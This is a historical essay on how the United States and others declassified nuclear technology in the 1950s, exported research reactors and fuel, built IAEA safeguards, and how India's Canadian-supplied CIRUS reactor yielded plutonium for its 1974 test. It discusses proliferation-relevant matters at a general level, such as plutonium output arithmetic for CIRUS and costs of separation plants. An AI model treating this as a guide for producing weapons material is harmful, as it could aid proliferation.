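| Year | Released | Still secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Some fission measurements, including how readily slow neutrons split uranium-235 | Most other nuclear data on the main uranium and plutonium isotopes |
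| 1953 | The main industrial methods of making heavy water; the number and arrangement of stages in a gaseous-diffusion enrichment plant | Design output of the heavy-water plants at Savannah River and Dana; how diffusion plants' barriers were made |
| 1955 | More on research reactors, including how to make their fuel; an early reprocessing method and its costs; prices of uranium and heavy water | Some technical details of that reprocessing method; production technology important to secret programs |
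| 1956 | Information needed to design, build and run civilian power reactors; reprocessing of their fuel; all heavy-water production technology; two older enrichment methods | Information mainly useful for military propulsion reactors or for reactors making weapons material |
| 1957 | Chemical processes used in the government's own reprocessing plants | Those plants' output and operating conditions |
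| 1958–59 | Controlled fusion; nearly all nuclear data; nearly all remaining chemistry | Fusion devices with a weapons use; revealing data from weapon tests; quantities and specifications of military material |

The exceptions became narrower with each decision. In 1950 the Commission was still withholding facts of nature, such as how uranium and plutonium behave when neutrons strike them. By 1957 it was mostly withholding facts about particular American plants, especially how much they produced. The Soviet Union could have used those facts to estimate the size of the American arsenal, but they were of little use to a country that wanted its first bomb. Such a country needed production methods, and the Commission was releasing those for plutonium.

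According to figures from the 1990s that Quist cites, the government had declassified all basic atomic science by 1953 and everything on civilian nuclear power by 1959, but only about half of the information on uranium enrichment by 1989.

### How reprocessing became public

Reprocessing, which separates the plutonium from used fuel, was on the Acheson-Lilienthal list of dangerous activities. But engineers in the 1950s also saw it as an ordinary part of nuclear power, and expected to recover the unburned uranium and use the plutonium as fuel. The Commission therefore had a civilian reason to release the chemistry, and France gave it another reason to do so.

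The Frenchman most responsible was Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist on the seven-member committee that organized the conference. He told the story in *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (1986), from the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. In the summer of 1942 he spent three months in Chicago with Glenn Seaborg, whose team was isolating the first visible trace of plutonium. He then led the plutonium work of the British-Canadian team in Montreal. The Americans gave that team almost no help with plutonium beyond some uranium containing a few milligrams of it. Goldschmidt's group used that sample, and Seaborg's opinion that solvents would prove the best approach, to work out its own method.

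After the war Goldschmidt returned to France, which the wartime partners had shut out. The Americans, British and Canadians had agreed in 1943 that none of them would pass atomic information to anyone else without the others' consent, and before Geneva they again settled among themselves what to publish. France was not part of the agreement and so was not bound by it. Goldschmidt persuaded his government to publish the French method, which had developed from the Montreal work and was "more or less what they were doing" in the United States and Britain. When the Americans and the British learned of the plan, he said, they decided to publish as well. He thought the chemistry would otherwise have stayed secret for a long time.

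The official list supports only part of this. The Commission's first declassification decision of 1955 already covered Redox, an earlier American reprocessing method, though not every technical detail. The Americans were moving toward some release, and their power industry would have kept asking for more. But the broad decisions on reprocessing came only in 1956 and 1957, after the French had spoken. France probably brought the release forward and made it fuller, but the claim that it broke a secret the others would have kept is harder to support.

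Some people did worry about the spread of weapons in those days, although Goldschmidt said that nobody did, because making a bomb seemed so difficult. In 1954 Molotov had warned about plutonium from power stations, and Rabi, who sat on the same organizing committee as Goldschmidt, was warning about India within weeks of the conference. But they were worried about plutonium and inspection, and neither seems to have tried to stop the chemists from publishing. France, which by Goldschmidt's account had so far only "played with the idea" of a weapon, tested one in February 1960.

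Purex, the reprocessing method presented at Geneva in 1955, takes its name from "plutonium", "uranium" and "extraction". *Purex process extraction cycles* (1994), a conference paper from the French atomic energy commission, says that Purex displaced the rival methods very quickly after the presentation because its solvent separates the valuable elements from the rest and stands up well to the intense radiation of used fuel. The process later proved easy to adapt to new requirements, and by 1994 every reprocessing plant in operation or planned worldwide used it.

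Publication must have helped too, because a country starting from nothing could adopt the method that the leading programs had already tested and described instead of paying to develop another. India chose Purex for the plant it opened at Trombay in 1964.

The method might not have stayed secret for long anyway. By Goldschmidt's account, the British and the Americans later discovered it independently of the Montreal group, although these were government teams with access to irradiated uranium, which few countries had in 1955. A published process also saves more than the time needed to discover it, since the reader knows that it works and can skip the failures. Besides getting the chemistry right, a plant has to handle fuel so radioactive that people must work behind thick shielding, using remote-controlled arms. The American exhibit in Geneva included a model of a separation plant and a laboratory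 with such arms.

### Competition and intelligence

Other countries were under the same pressure to disclose as France. Each wanted to appear the most advanced and the most generous, and a secret lost much of its value once a rival was about to publish it. Goldschmidt recalled that the organizers did not know whether the conference would succeed until the Soviet papers arrived. After that, he said, "we knew that everybody was going to start speaking".

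The Soviet Union had started supplying electricity from a small nuclear power station in 1954, and it did not want an American research reactor to overshadow this. In June 1955 it invited scientists from 41 countries to its own conference in Moscow, to be held a month before Geneva, and it took those who attended to see the station. At Geneva it showed models of three reactors and a film about building and running a power reactor. The British were there to sell, and the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission counted 37 British exhibitors at the city's trade fair, against 20 from the United States and 49 from France. Krige cites a newspaper report that British firms received serious inquiries from 33 countries within days.

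Under the old rules, each of the three wartime partners could veto a release. This worked while only they had information to publish. By 1955 France and the Soviet Union could publish whatever they liked, and neither had a reason to wait. The partners could still block each other's releases, but Goldschmidt's story shows that France would then have got the credit.

According to American specialists, the conference also showed that foreign scientists had independently measured many of the same nuclear quantities and got the same results. The Commission welcomed this as a check on its data, but it also meant that the United States had been withholding data that several of its rivals already had.

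Krige mainly argues that the conference was a means of spying. In 1950 a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner advised the State Department on science and foreign relations. In a secret appendix to its report, the panel recommended using international meetings to find out what foreign scientists were doing. Scientists were to do this informally, through "free and open discussion". Rabi had been on the panel. The Soviet delegation of 78 included secret policemen.

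Krige finds a precedent in the American program that had sent radioactive isotopes to foreign laboratories since 1947. Recipients had to report on their work every six months and let qualified scientists of any nationality visit. Strauss, who led the American delegation to Geneva in 1955, was an ordinary member of the Commission when the program began. He opposed it and lost the vote four to one. He did not want to help scientists who might work for an enemy "one jot or tittle". The majority thought the exchange would make the country safer, partly because American scientists would see what others did with the material.

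Krige's argument is persuasive about what the Americans learned at Geneva but weaker on whether they planned to learn it. He infers Rabi's intentions from Rabi's place on the panel and cites no instructions to the delegates. Many Americans had supposed that Soviet science depended on spies and captured Germans. At Geneva they were surprised by how competent the Soviet scientists and engineers were, and by how many students were in training. Secrecy had hidden each country's progress from the other, and the open meeting corrected a mistake that might have done serious harm.

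### The second conference and the end of civilian secrecy

After Geneva, the Commission kept expanding what it released. A new guide in December 1956 was meant to let industry build and operate power reactors "and their associated processing plants". In February 1957, about 80 reviewers, working in shifts, began going through another 18,677 secret documents. They released 49 per cent in full, compared with 35 per cent in the first review.

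The second Geneva conference, in September 1958, was about twice as large as the first. The IAEA counted 2,135 papers from 46 governments and six international organizations, and 2,692 participants. The new subject was nuclear fusion, the joining of light atoms that powers the hydrogen bomb. Physicists hoped to control it to generate electricity. In 1955 the Commission had admitted little more than that it was interested in fusion and where the work was being done. Just before the 1958 conference, the United States and Britain announced that they were declassifying their fusion research. (Quist mistakenly dates both the announcement and the conference to 1957.) The Commission risked little by declassifying this research, since it kept anything with a weapons use secret and nobody could yet make a fusion reactor work.

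The release of fission technology mattered more. The rules that took effect in January 1960 left almost nothing secret about isolating and handling plutonium. Quist, who spent his career in classification, notes that this information was useful for "separating plutonium for nuclear weapons" as well as for power.

Within six years of the 1954 Act, the plutonium route was in principle public up to the weapon itself. A government could read how to build a heavy-water reactor, make the heavy water and reprocess the fuel. It still needed uranium, money, a reactor of some size and people with practical experience. The Commission tried to keep the other route, enrichment, secret.

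### Enrichment, and a secret taken back

Even enrichment was not entirely secret. During the war the United States had enriched uranium in several ways, including one that separated the isotopes with magnets and another that used temperature differences in a liquid. It had dropped both for bomb production in favor of gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's list, the magnetic method was declassified in stages: the single separating unit in 1952, the large arrays of magnets in 1953, and the design and performance of whole plants in 1956. The Commission also released everything on the temperature method in 1956.

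The list gives no reasons, but presumably the Commission thought that nobody would choose a method that the United States had found too expensive. A government that wants a few bombs and does not care what they cost may well choose it, as Iraq did in the 1980s. The Department of Energy's reviewers later accepted this point in their 1997 report on classification policy, which included the principle that technology obsolete by American standards might still deserve secrecy because it was useful to "terrorists and proliferators".

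The Commission protected gaseous diffusion much better, though not completely. Smyth's official account of the bomb project had described the principle in August 1945, and by 1953 the Commission had released the number and arrangement of the stages. It kept secret the barriers, the features unique to the plants' compressors, and, for many years, how much the plants produced.

It is hard to judge whether publishing the principle helped the Soviet Union. The Soviets learned from it that the method worked on a large scale, which could have saved them years on alternatives. But they did not depend on Smyth's book, because Fuchs had worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion and was passing information to Moscow during the war. A country without spies would have gained more from the book, but it would still have lacked the barriers and the enormous supply of electricity, and the cost of these provided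 much of the protection that people credited to secrecy.

The gas centrifuge could remove that protection. It is a cylinder that spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the wall. A centrifuge plant needs far less electricity than a diffusion plant, can start small and is much easier to hide. American scientists had tried centrifuges during the war and dropped them. The army released the general theory in its first declassification guide in March 1946. In 1948 the Commission released more theory but withheld experimental work and mechanical designs for enriching uranium.

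The design that changed this came from the Soviet Union. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist whom the Soviets had taken prisoner at the end of the war, worked there with other captured specialists on a simple, reliable centrifuge. After his release in 1956, he found that Western researchers were well behind. Starting in 1958, he rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia under a contract with the Commission, and his group described it in reports that anyone could obtain.

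These reports fit badly with the 1948 rule. Perhaps officials did not expect the machine to be of much use. The Commission later put similar reasoning into a written policy for new enrichment methods. Research could stay open until a method had "a reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities, and all further work was secret. The weakness of such a policy is that the results that show a method is promising become public just before the secrecy begins.

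In 1960 the Commission adopted a classification guide for the centrifuge, after coordinating its policy with Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. The governments had to act together because each had the knowledge or the researchers, and any one could have undone the secrecy by publishing, as France had done with reprocessing.

The reversal could not recall the reports, which were already in libraries, or keep the machine from the Soviet Union, where it had come from. The secrecy may even have drawn attention to the subject, as the disappearance of American fission papers had during the war.

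The governments could still protect everything that came later. Zippe's group had shown that a single small machine worked. A weapons program needs thousands that run for years without breaking, connected so that each passes its product to the next, and factories that can make them to a high standard. In 1960, nearly all of the knowledge needed to do this was still to come. Over the following decades the machines became longer, faster and much more productive, and the details stayed out of the open literature. The delay from this secrecy was worthwhile, although a patient country could start from the published design and work out the rest, as R. Scott Kemp's later study of centrifuge programs bears out.

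Commercial pressure then weakened the secrecy, as it had with reactors. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany formed a company, URENCO, to sell enrichment, and in 1972 they asked for looser rules to help the business. In 1974 they moved part of the technology into a "Restricted" category that required an easier clearance, and the United States did something similar in 1978 for a plant in Ohio. More suppliers and their employees now had to handle the designs. Pakistan began its centrifuge program in the 1970s with drawings that one such employee had taken from the Netherlands. This suggests that the machines developed after 1960 were worth keeping secret, and that the people who built them were a weak point in that secrecy.

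## Reactors, fuel and training sent abroad, 1955–1965

Engineers could learn how a reactor worked from published reports, but a country also needed fuel, equipment and people with some practical experience. From 1955, friendly governments could send students to the United States for training and ask it for a technical library. A government with an agreement for cooperation could also buy a research reactor from an American company and lease enriched uranium to run it.

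American planners treated the research reactor as a first step toward nuclear power. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (January 1955) argued that no country could realistically plan a power reactor before it had a group of trained people. The Board, which coordinated the government's overseas programs, also advised agencies to announce peaceful projects just before and after the dates when they expected heavy news coverage of weapons tests.

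### What a recipient got

Most of the early agreements covered research only. They let a country lease up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. The Board had expected recipients to pay the whole cost of their reactors, which ran from $100,000 to several million dollars, but on 11 June 1955 Eisenhower offered that the United States would pay half.

In practice the Atomic Energy Commission gave each approved project $350,000, whatever the reactor cost. The Commission and the State Department reported on the program to the National Security Council, whose executive secretary, James Lay, circulated the reports. Three of them, each published as *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, cover December 1957 to October 1960. The 1959 report lists nineteen grants and the estimated cost of most of the projects. The grant covered nearly half the cost of a small reactor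 in South Vietnam but only 3.5 per cent of Belgium's $10 million project. For the richer countries, whose governments paid nearly the whole cost, the grant was an incentive to buy American.

The main training center was a school that opened in March 1955 at the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Students paid about $500 for a seven-month course of lectures, laboratory work and practice with reactors and their components. The Board had planned for up to 20 students in the first course, but 30 students from 19 countries completed it. Oak Ridge ran four-week courses on using radioactive isotopes.

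A technical library contained about 10,000 research reports, abstracts of some 50,000 more reports and articles, and 25,000 sets of index cards. The Commission kept sending additions and asked recipients for their own unclassified papers in return.

| Date | Agreements in force | American research reactors abroad | Foreign trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1955 | 22 | The Geneva exhibit, sold to Switzerland | 70 enrolled at Argonne so far |
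| June 1958 | 41 | 25 built, under construction or on order, in 16 countries | 328 enrolled at Argonne so far |
| June 1959 | 43 | 17 running, 16 under construction | More than 1,800 on all courses and individual programs |
| October 1960 | 41 | No total given | About 2,500 in all |

The number of agreements fell in 1960 because the United States let four expire, hoping those countries would turn to the new international agency. It also closed the grant program that June. According to Lay's 1960 report, the Commission had committed 22 grants, worth $7.7 million in total, but had paid only six, because it paid on completion and many projects were late. Lay also expected some countries to struggle to make full use of their reactors. Sales were falling, partly because customers had learned to design and build reactors themselves.

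### From agreement to operation in Japan

Japan received a technical library before it had a research agreement, which took effect on 27 December 1955. A Japanese buyer then ordered a small reactor from the American company Atomics International. It was a "water boiler", fueled by a uranium compound dissolved in water. Japan's first reactor, almost certainly this one, started up in August 1957. A 10-megawatt reactor that received one of the grants was more than a year late, and Lay's 1960 report attributed much of the delay to the American manufacturers.

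The research agreement soon became too limited, and a broader one replaced it in December 1958. The new agreement covered power reactors and allowed Japan 2,700 kilograms of uranium-235 over ten years, though Japan had asked for 7,000.

The early research agreements gave American representatives the right to observe the fuel leased from the United States and the reactor that used it. American policy also required countries to send used fuel for reprocessing to plants in the United States, or to other plants under arrangements that the US government accepted. This was probably the most useful condition, because a country that sent its used fuel away could not separate the plutonium in it.

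For the first few years, the United States made little use of these rights. In a joint progress report in 1957, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told the Council that nobody had yet carried out an inspection under the agreements. Lay (1958) reported that by June of that year American teams had inspected the start-up and early operation of six reactors without difficulty. By October 1960, American safeguards applied to 62 facilities in 23 countries.

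Inspectors had no right to visit a reactor or laboratory that a country had built with its own materials, and no inspection could cover what its engineers had learned. Argentina's research agreement took effect in July 1955. Within three years the Argentines had built an Argonaut-type reactor, made its fuel elements themselves, and were talking about exporting copies of the reactor for less than $100,000 each.

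### From 20 per cent to weapons-grade fuel

American policy in 1955 was to export only fuel that was "not of weapons quality", which in practice meant uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less. The joint report of 1957 mentioned exceptions for gram quantities used in research and for limited amounts used in materials-testing reactors. In March 1958 the Commission authorized exports of uranium enriched up to 90 per cent for research reactors generally.

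Lay's 1958 report gives two reasons: highly enriched fuel made reactors more efficient and economical, and American manufacturers were having "considerable difficulty" making sound fuel elements at 20 per cent. The lower enrichment caused trouble because manufacturers had to fit more than four times as much uranium into the fuel as at 90 per cent, or build a larger core with a weaker flow of neutrons. A core that needs 8 kilograms of uranium-235 contains 40 kilograms of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment, but only about 9 kilograms at 90 per cent.

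The change had one advantage for safety, because fuel enriched to 90 per cent contains very little uranium-238 and so the reactor makes hardly any plutonium. But the fresh fuel was now bomb material that needed no further enrichment.

The Commission required that no core contain more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235 and that the recipient accept the fuller safeguards that the United States wrote into its power agreements. The limit kept each core well below the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU that the international agency later treated as roughly enough for a first bomb, but a country could have several reactors. The agreements also allowed extra material for fuel in the pipeline, which according to the State Department and AEC roughly tripled the stated amounts. Much of the extra would have been used fuel, too radioactive to steal easily, though a government with a reprocessing plant could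 have recovered the uranium.

Customers asked for 90 per cent enriched fuel once it was available. By mid-1959 Lay's reports described a trend toward amending research agreements to allow more uranium at higher enrichment. Governments later spent decades converting these reactors back to fuel unsuitable for bombs.

By October 1960, the United States had shipped only 825 kilograms of uranium-235, counting all enrichments, out of the 20,000 kilograms that Eisenhower had set aside in 1956 for use abroad. The average enrichment was only about 4 per cent, so most of the uranium by weight was far from weapons grade. The 1959 report gives 286 kilograms shipped up to that June, while the 1960 report gives 486 for what should be the same period.

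### What officials thought about diversion

Officials recognized early that there were greater dangers than the fuel they sent abroad. In October 1955, two months after the Geneva conference, Commission analyst Harold Knapp showed the State Department a draft paper on the controls needed for exported material. *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), a department memorandum by P. J. Farley, summarizes Knapp's argument that the main threat would come from the spread of power reactors and plutonium separation.

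Knapp also estimated that any reasonably advanced industrial country could now use open publications to build a plant that separated about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, for about half a million dollars. A natural-uranium reactor to supply the plant would cost $10 million to $15 million. By his figures, a source of material for several bombs a year would cost about 1 to 1.5 times as much as Belgium's research reactor project. He concluded that the threat of a weapons capability in countries "like the Netherlands, Israel, Argentina and many others" was not remote.

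Knapp was probably too optimistic about the separation plant. France started building one in 1955, with chemists who had worked on plutonium since the war, but ran into serious difficulties and did not have it running continuously until January 1959. His estimate may describe what the equipment would cost a team that already knew how to use it. His main point still holds, because the release of technical information had made the plutonium route much easier to plan, and limits on American fuel did not constrain reactors that burned natural uranium.

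The joint report of 1957 pointed out that the Council's policy covered only the diversion of material the United States had supplied. It called plutonium made with American fuel and equipment an equally important problem, "if not more important". From November 1956 the United States offered to buy such plutonium at $12 a gram and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. This gave power companies a reason to sell their plutonium, but 5 kilograms would have brought in only $60,000, hardly enough to tempt a government that wanted a bomb.

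Nobody in these reports proposed slowing the exports until inspection worked. In the only dissent attached to the 1957 report, Commission member Thomas Murray complained that the United States was building too few large power reactors to keep its lead. A year later, officials still called inspection "potentially a serious political problem" and doubted they could find and train enough inspectors for a worldwide system. They hoped tamper-proof instruments would reduce the number needed.

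The slow growth of nuclear power gave them more time than they had expected. Europe had a coal surplus and new oil and gas discoveries, and by late 1960 only one power station had qualified under a joint American-European program meant to produce a million kilowatts. Far less plutonium was building up in used fuel abroad than the 1957 plans implied.

### The other suppliers

The Soviet Union announced its own aid program in 1955. By mid-1959 it had supplied 2-megawatt research reactors to Romania, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland and Hungary, and one of 6.5 to 10 megawatts to China. It had also helped Yugoslavia and Egypt with reactors and offered assistance to more than a dozen other countries, from Norway to Burma. Bloc countries could send scientists to a joint research institute at Dubna.

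The Soviet government advertised its aid as having "no strings attached", meaning no inspection. When the Americans asked whether it would adopt similar safeguards, the State Department and AEC called its reply evasive. It perhaps felt little need for formal inspections in Eastern Europe, where it had other ways of controlling governments. But its offers of aid without inspection made American conditions harder to defend elsewhere. In 1960 India was looking for a large power reactor, and American officials heard that Moscow might offer one on easy credit and without safeguards.

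Britain and Canada were more cooperative. Britain's draft agreements with West Germany and Japan included safeguards comparable to the American ones, and Canada told governments seeking its uranium that sales contracts would require safeguards. Britain competed with the United States mainly on price and credit. It sold large power reactors to Italy and Japan, then protested that American fuel guarantees and deferred payments put its companies at an unfair disadvantage. This rivalry made nuclear power cheaper for buyers without obviously weakening the safeguards.

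France was the main exception among the Western suppliers. In 1959 the United States tried to get uranium producers to agree that they would all require safeguards on their sales. All the major producers outside the Soviet bloc except France said they were willing if the others joined, so one refusal could release them all. France endorsed the type of inspection system that the international agency should run, but reserved its position on its own exports.

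Suppliers were also losing bargaining power. Uranium had been scarce in 1953, but by 1959 there was a world surplus, so a buyer who disliked one seller's conditions could look for another. The United States changed its rules in May 1958 to let American producers sell natural uranium abroad under license. A country could buy up to 1,000 kilograms in total without safeguards. The limit was fairly cautious, since a 10-megawatt Japanese reactor needed about three tons.

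India drew on several foreign suppliers. By 1959 it was running a research reactor on British enriched uranium and building a larger one, CIRUS, with Canadian assistance and American heavy water. The 1957 report described India as "determined to avoid safeguards" and reluctant to depend on the United States.

The United States weakened its own position most clearly in Western Europe. In 1958 it negotiated a large program with Euratom, the new atomic energy community of France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries. The plan included 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 over twenty years. Euratom would inspect its own members on principles both sides accepted. The United States could check how well the system worked and end the program if Euratom did not follow those principles. Sterling Cole, the former American congressman who headed the international agency, thought his agency should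 do the inspecting. Lay's 1958 report called that "politically infeasible" and justified the exception by citing the members' ties to NATO. It also predicted complaints from countries with stricter terms, which could now ask why allies were allowed to inspect themselves.

### The founding of the Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of the pool of nuclear material that Eisenhower had proposed in 1953. Early drafts of its statute gave inspection a minor role. The State Department recorded that the March 1955 version provided for some inspection but did not list it among the Agency's functions. The following winter, officials from State, Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission wrote a fuller system of safeguards, which they considered the minimum for American support.

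The eight countries drafting the charter argued longest about who would run the Agency. They considered weighting votes by contribution but found contributions too hard to value. They also considered permanent seats for the most advanced countries, but all eight wanted one. In the end they gave operating authority to a Board of Governors, chosen by a formula that balanced suppliers and recipients, and gave the full membership control over the budget. They circulated this draft in August 1955, and two months later the United States invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to join the drafting.

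Delegates from more than 80 countries met in New York in September 1956 to settle the text. India's Homi Bhabha led the criticism of the safeguards. He objected that they would bind only countries that needed the Agency's help, while the powers with weapons and their own supplies escaped inspection. He also argued that they would not work well, because a country could apply what it learned from an inspected project in a separate program of its own. He opposed giving the Agency control over the plutonium that a country's reactors produced, since India planned to use plutonium as fuel.

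Bhabha's complaint about fairness was hard to answer, and his point about parallel programs was correct. But that second point equally supports inspecting everything a country does, which India was even less willing to accept. The conference compromised on plutonium by letting countries keep what they needed for research and power under continuing safeguards, and letting the Agency take custody of any excess. The conference approved the charter unanimously in October, and the Agency began work in Vienna a year later.

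The Agency had much less to offer than Eisenhower had imagined. In late 1954 the United States set aside 100 kilograms of fissile material for it. The Operations Coordinating Board, in its *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954), treated this as useful evidence of good faith. In 1956 the United States raised its offer to 5,000 kilograms, plus an amount matching other members' contributions. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. But American law barred the United States from selling to the Agency on better terms than it gave domestic users, so a country could do just as well by dealing with Washington directly. Because natural uranium was also plentiful, few governments had a reason to accept the Agency's inspectors in return for its supplies.

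### Bargaining over inspection

The Board first debated a general system of safeguards in June 1959. India's governor led the opposition "ably", in the words of Lay's 1959 report, and the Board put off a decision. The Americans and their allies had persuaded the Agency's staff to begin with the easier cases, so the draft covered reactors up to 100 megawatts of heat and left larger reactors and reprocessing plants for later.

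Starting with small reactors made the inspection system easier to accept and gave inspectors experience. But it left out the reactors that would make the most plutonium and the reprocessing plants that would separate it. American officials expected that a reprocessing plant might need inspectors living on site, which most governments would not have accepted in 1960.

The Board approved the draft provisionally in April 1960 and sent it to the Agency's annual conference in September. India and four other countries proposed a resolution that, in the American view, would have made the system ineffective. The conference voted by more than two to one to reject the resolution and return the draft to the Board for action. To answer the charge that inspection violated sovereignty, the United States offered to let the Agency inspect four American reactors. The offer was symbolic, since the United States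 made its weapons material elsewhere. Eight countries also said they would discuss transferring the safeguards in their agreements with the United States to the Agency. Japan had volunteered to do this in 1958. Its 10-megawatt reactor, which used uranium that Canada had donated, was the first project for which the Agency supplied fuel under its own safeguards.

The Agency could inspect only what it had supplied and what governments chose to place under its authority. Its founders made inspection a condition of assistance, so a country that built a reactor from its own resources had no obligation to accept it. Universal inspection would have meant asking every member to open all its plants, including the three members that already had weapons when the charter was written. A dispute over similar demands had already helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

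The IAEA's Board of Governors adopted the first safeguards system in January 1961. After the Soviet Union dropped its opposition around 1963, the Board extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964, replaced them with a broader set in 1965, and added reprocessing plants only in 1966. A country could still run a safeguarded reactor beside one that no inspector had a right to enter. The new rules also did not automatically apply to earlier exports such as the CIRUS reactor, which Canada had agreed to supply before the IAEA existed.

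## India: from the CIRUS reactor to the 1974 test

CIRUS made the plutonium for the device that India exploded on 18 May 1974. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both on India's promise of peaceful use. When *Dateline New Delhi* (Foreign Policy, 1986) reviewed the case, India was still the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes.

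### A reactor from Canada

India had an atomic energy program before anyone offered it a reactor. The outbreak of war in 1939 kept Homi Bhabha, a physicist with a Cambridge doctorate, in India, where he founded a physics institute in 1945 with money from his late uncle's charitable trust. In January 1947, seven months before independence, Jawaharlal Nehru, soon to be prime minister, said that atomic energy might serve war or peace and that India would "develop it to the fullest". India created an Atomic Energy Commission in 1948. The historian Sarkar (2022) argues in *Ploughshares and Swords* that Nehru and Bhabha wanted "freedom of action" above all. They bought from as many suppliers as they could and favored equipment that could serve peaceful or military purposes.

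Britain helped first, with drawings and enriched fuel for a one-megawatt pool reactor called Apsara, which Indian engineers built and started in August 1956. It was too small to matter for weapons, but it gave the engineers practice. Bhabha also wanted a heavy-water reactor. In the summer of 1954 he asked the British for help with one of about 5 megawatts and offered thorium in the same letter, but they were not eager to help.

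Canada's state-owned reactor company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, hoped for a foothold in the Indian market, and talks began in late 1954. Canada offered a 40-megawatt reactor, eight times as powerful as the one Bhabha had asked the British about, as aid under the Colombo Plan, a scheme for economic development in the Commonwealth. The reactor was a copy of Canada's NRX and, according to *Exporting Disaster* (Martin, 1996), the country's first reactor export.

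Canada and India signed the agreement on 28 April 1956. According to an archive's summary, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid for design, manufacture and supervision, while India provided the site at Trombay, near Bombay, and local labor and materials. Canada also promised to train Indian staff and to send experts for construction and initial operation. The fuel would come from either country, on terms to be settled before the reactor was ready. By leaving this open, Canada gave up much of its bargaining power.

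The heavy water came from the United States, but accounts of the sale differ. Sarkar describes American supplies of 10 tons in 1955 and 20 tons in 1956 for a different, small reactor of Indian design. *Foreign Policy*, using American export records, gives India's first import as 19 tons for CIRUS in 1960. The earlier figures may be for sales agreed but not yet carried out. Sarkar adds that Strauss had let heavy water go to India outside any agreement for cooperation, hoping that a wider partnership would follow. American research agreements at least gave the United States a right to observe what it had supplied, but no such agreement covered this sale.

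The reactor first ran in 1960.

### The wording of the promises

India promised in the 1956 agreement to use the reactor for "peaceful purposes only", but the agreement contained no safeguards. Canada tried to add safeguards four years later, when the two sides finally had to settle the question of fuel, but the result was so weak that both governments wanted to keep it secret.

Canada's terms for supplying fuel to India survive because Harry Williamson, a diplomat at the Canadian embassy in Washington, showed them to an American official in April 1960, on the condition that the American did not keep a copy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) describes the document he showed, a letter of 6 February 1960 from Canada's high commissioner in New Delhi to Nehru. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India would use that fuel, and any plutonium made from it, only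 for peaceful purposes. India's own Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. India would agree to a joint audit if Canada asked for one, but the two countries would have to write the report together.

The audit covered only plutonium from the Canadian fuel. The reactor would burn Indian fuel as well, and the letter conceded that nobody could tell afterwards which plutonium had come from which. India therefore had the option of offering Canada an equivalent amount at a fair market price. (The Carnegie Endowment (2006) has the United States supplying the half of the first fuel load that Canada did not. The letter mentions only Canadian and Indian fuel, so this is probably a mistake.)

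The American contract for the heavy water, dated 16 March 1960, allowed India to use the water only in work related to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" and barred India from reselling it. The State Department (1970) quoted the contract's central clause in a telegram.

Neither supplier had defined "peaceful", which left a real gap in 1960 because the United States was studying the use of nuclear explosions to dig harbors and canals, in a program called Plowshare. The American clause also did not mention plutonium, so it was open to argument whether the promise about the heavy water covered the plutonium the reactor made with it. Neither supplier had a say over reprocessing, although the United States controlled it for the fuel it leased to other countries. India could keep its used fuel and do what it liked with it, as long as it kept its promise of peaceful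 use.

Williamson was embarrassed by the letter and said off the record that he disagreed with it completely. Lorne Gray, the president of the Canadian reactor company, had negotiated the terms with Bhabha, and Canada's foreign ministry learned of them only afterwards. Bhabha had wanted to keep the agreement from his own government too. Williamson explained that by then India could have finished the reactor alone and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. The Canadians feared that if India did so, the reactor would break down and damage their reputation, so they accepted the terms they could get to keep their advisers on the site.

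The American told Williamson he thought Canada had no safeguards at all. He worried that other countries would hear of the deal and demand the same terms, and that American manufacturers would press Washington to give way. He was right about the letter. But the United States' own contract with India, signed six weeks earlier, gave it no right of inspection either.

### A bomb's worth of plutonium a year

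CIRUS produced 40 megawatts of heat. *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (Rajaraman, 2008) puts its output at 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, or one megawatt of heat sustained for a day. A year of continuous operation would therefore yield 40 × 365 × 0.9 grams, or about 13 kilograms. Reactors stop for repairs and refueling, so the real figure is lower. It is 6.6 kilograms at 50 per cent use and 10.5 kilograms at 80 per cent, the range given in *Indian Military Nuclear Programme* (Subramanian, 2015).

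The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one device. CIRUS would have needed nine to fifteen months to make that much. Rajaraman allows 5 kilograms per weapon, which would mean one to two weapons a year. By either count, the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants would have called CIRUS dangerous, and Canada had given it to India as development aid.

India also needed a plant to separate the plutonium. In 1959 Bhabha bought designs for one from Vitro International, an arm of the American firm that had designed a Purex plant for the US weapons program at Hanford. Vitro sold the engineering for a process whose chemistry had been public since Geneva. Sarkar points out that the sale was legal and, at the time, uncontroversial. Edward Durell Stone, the architect of the new American embassy in New Delhi, introduced Bhabha to the company and later designed the plant's façade.

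Indian engineers built the plant at Trombay and opened it in 1964. Because they had built it themselves, no outside inspector had any right to enter. Bhabha announced that it had been "designed and built entirely by our own scientists and engineers", which was true only of the construction. In a 2005 talk, *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, Paul Leventhal, a former Senate staff member who investigated the exports in the 1970s, overstated the foreign role by attributing the plant to a "secret consortium" of American and European companies. Sarkar's account, that Indians adapted foreign designs and built the plant themselves, rests on more evidence and fits the five years the job took.

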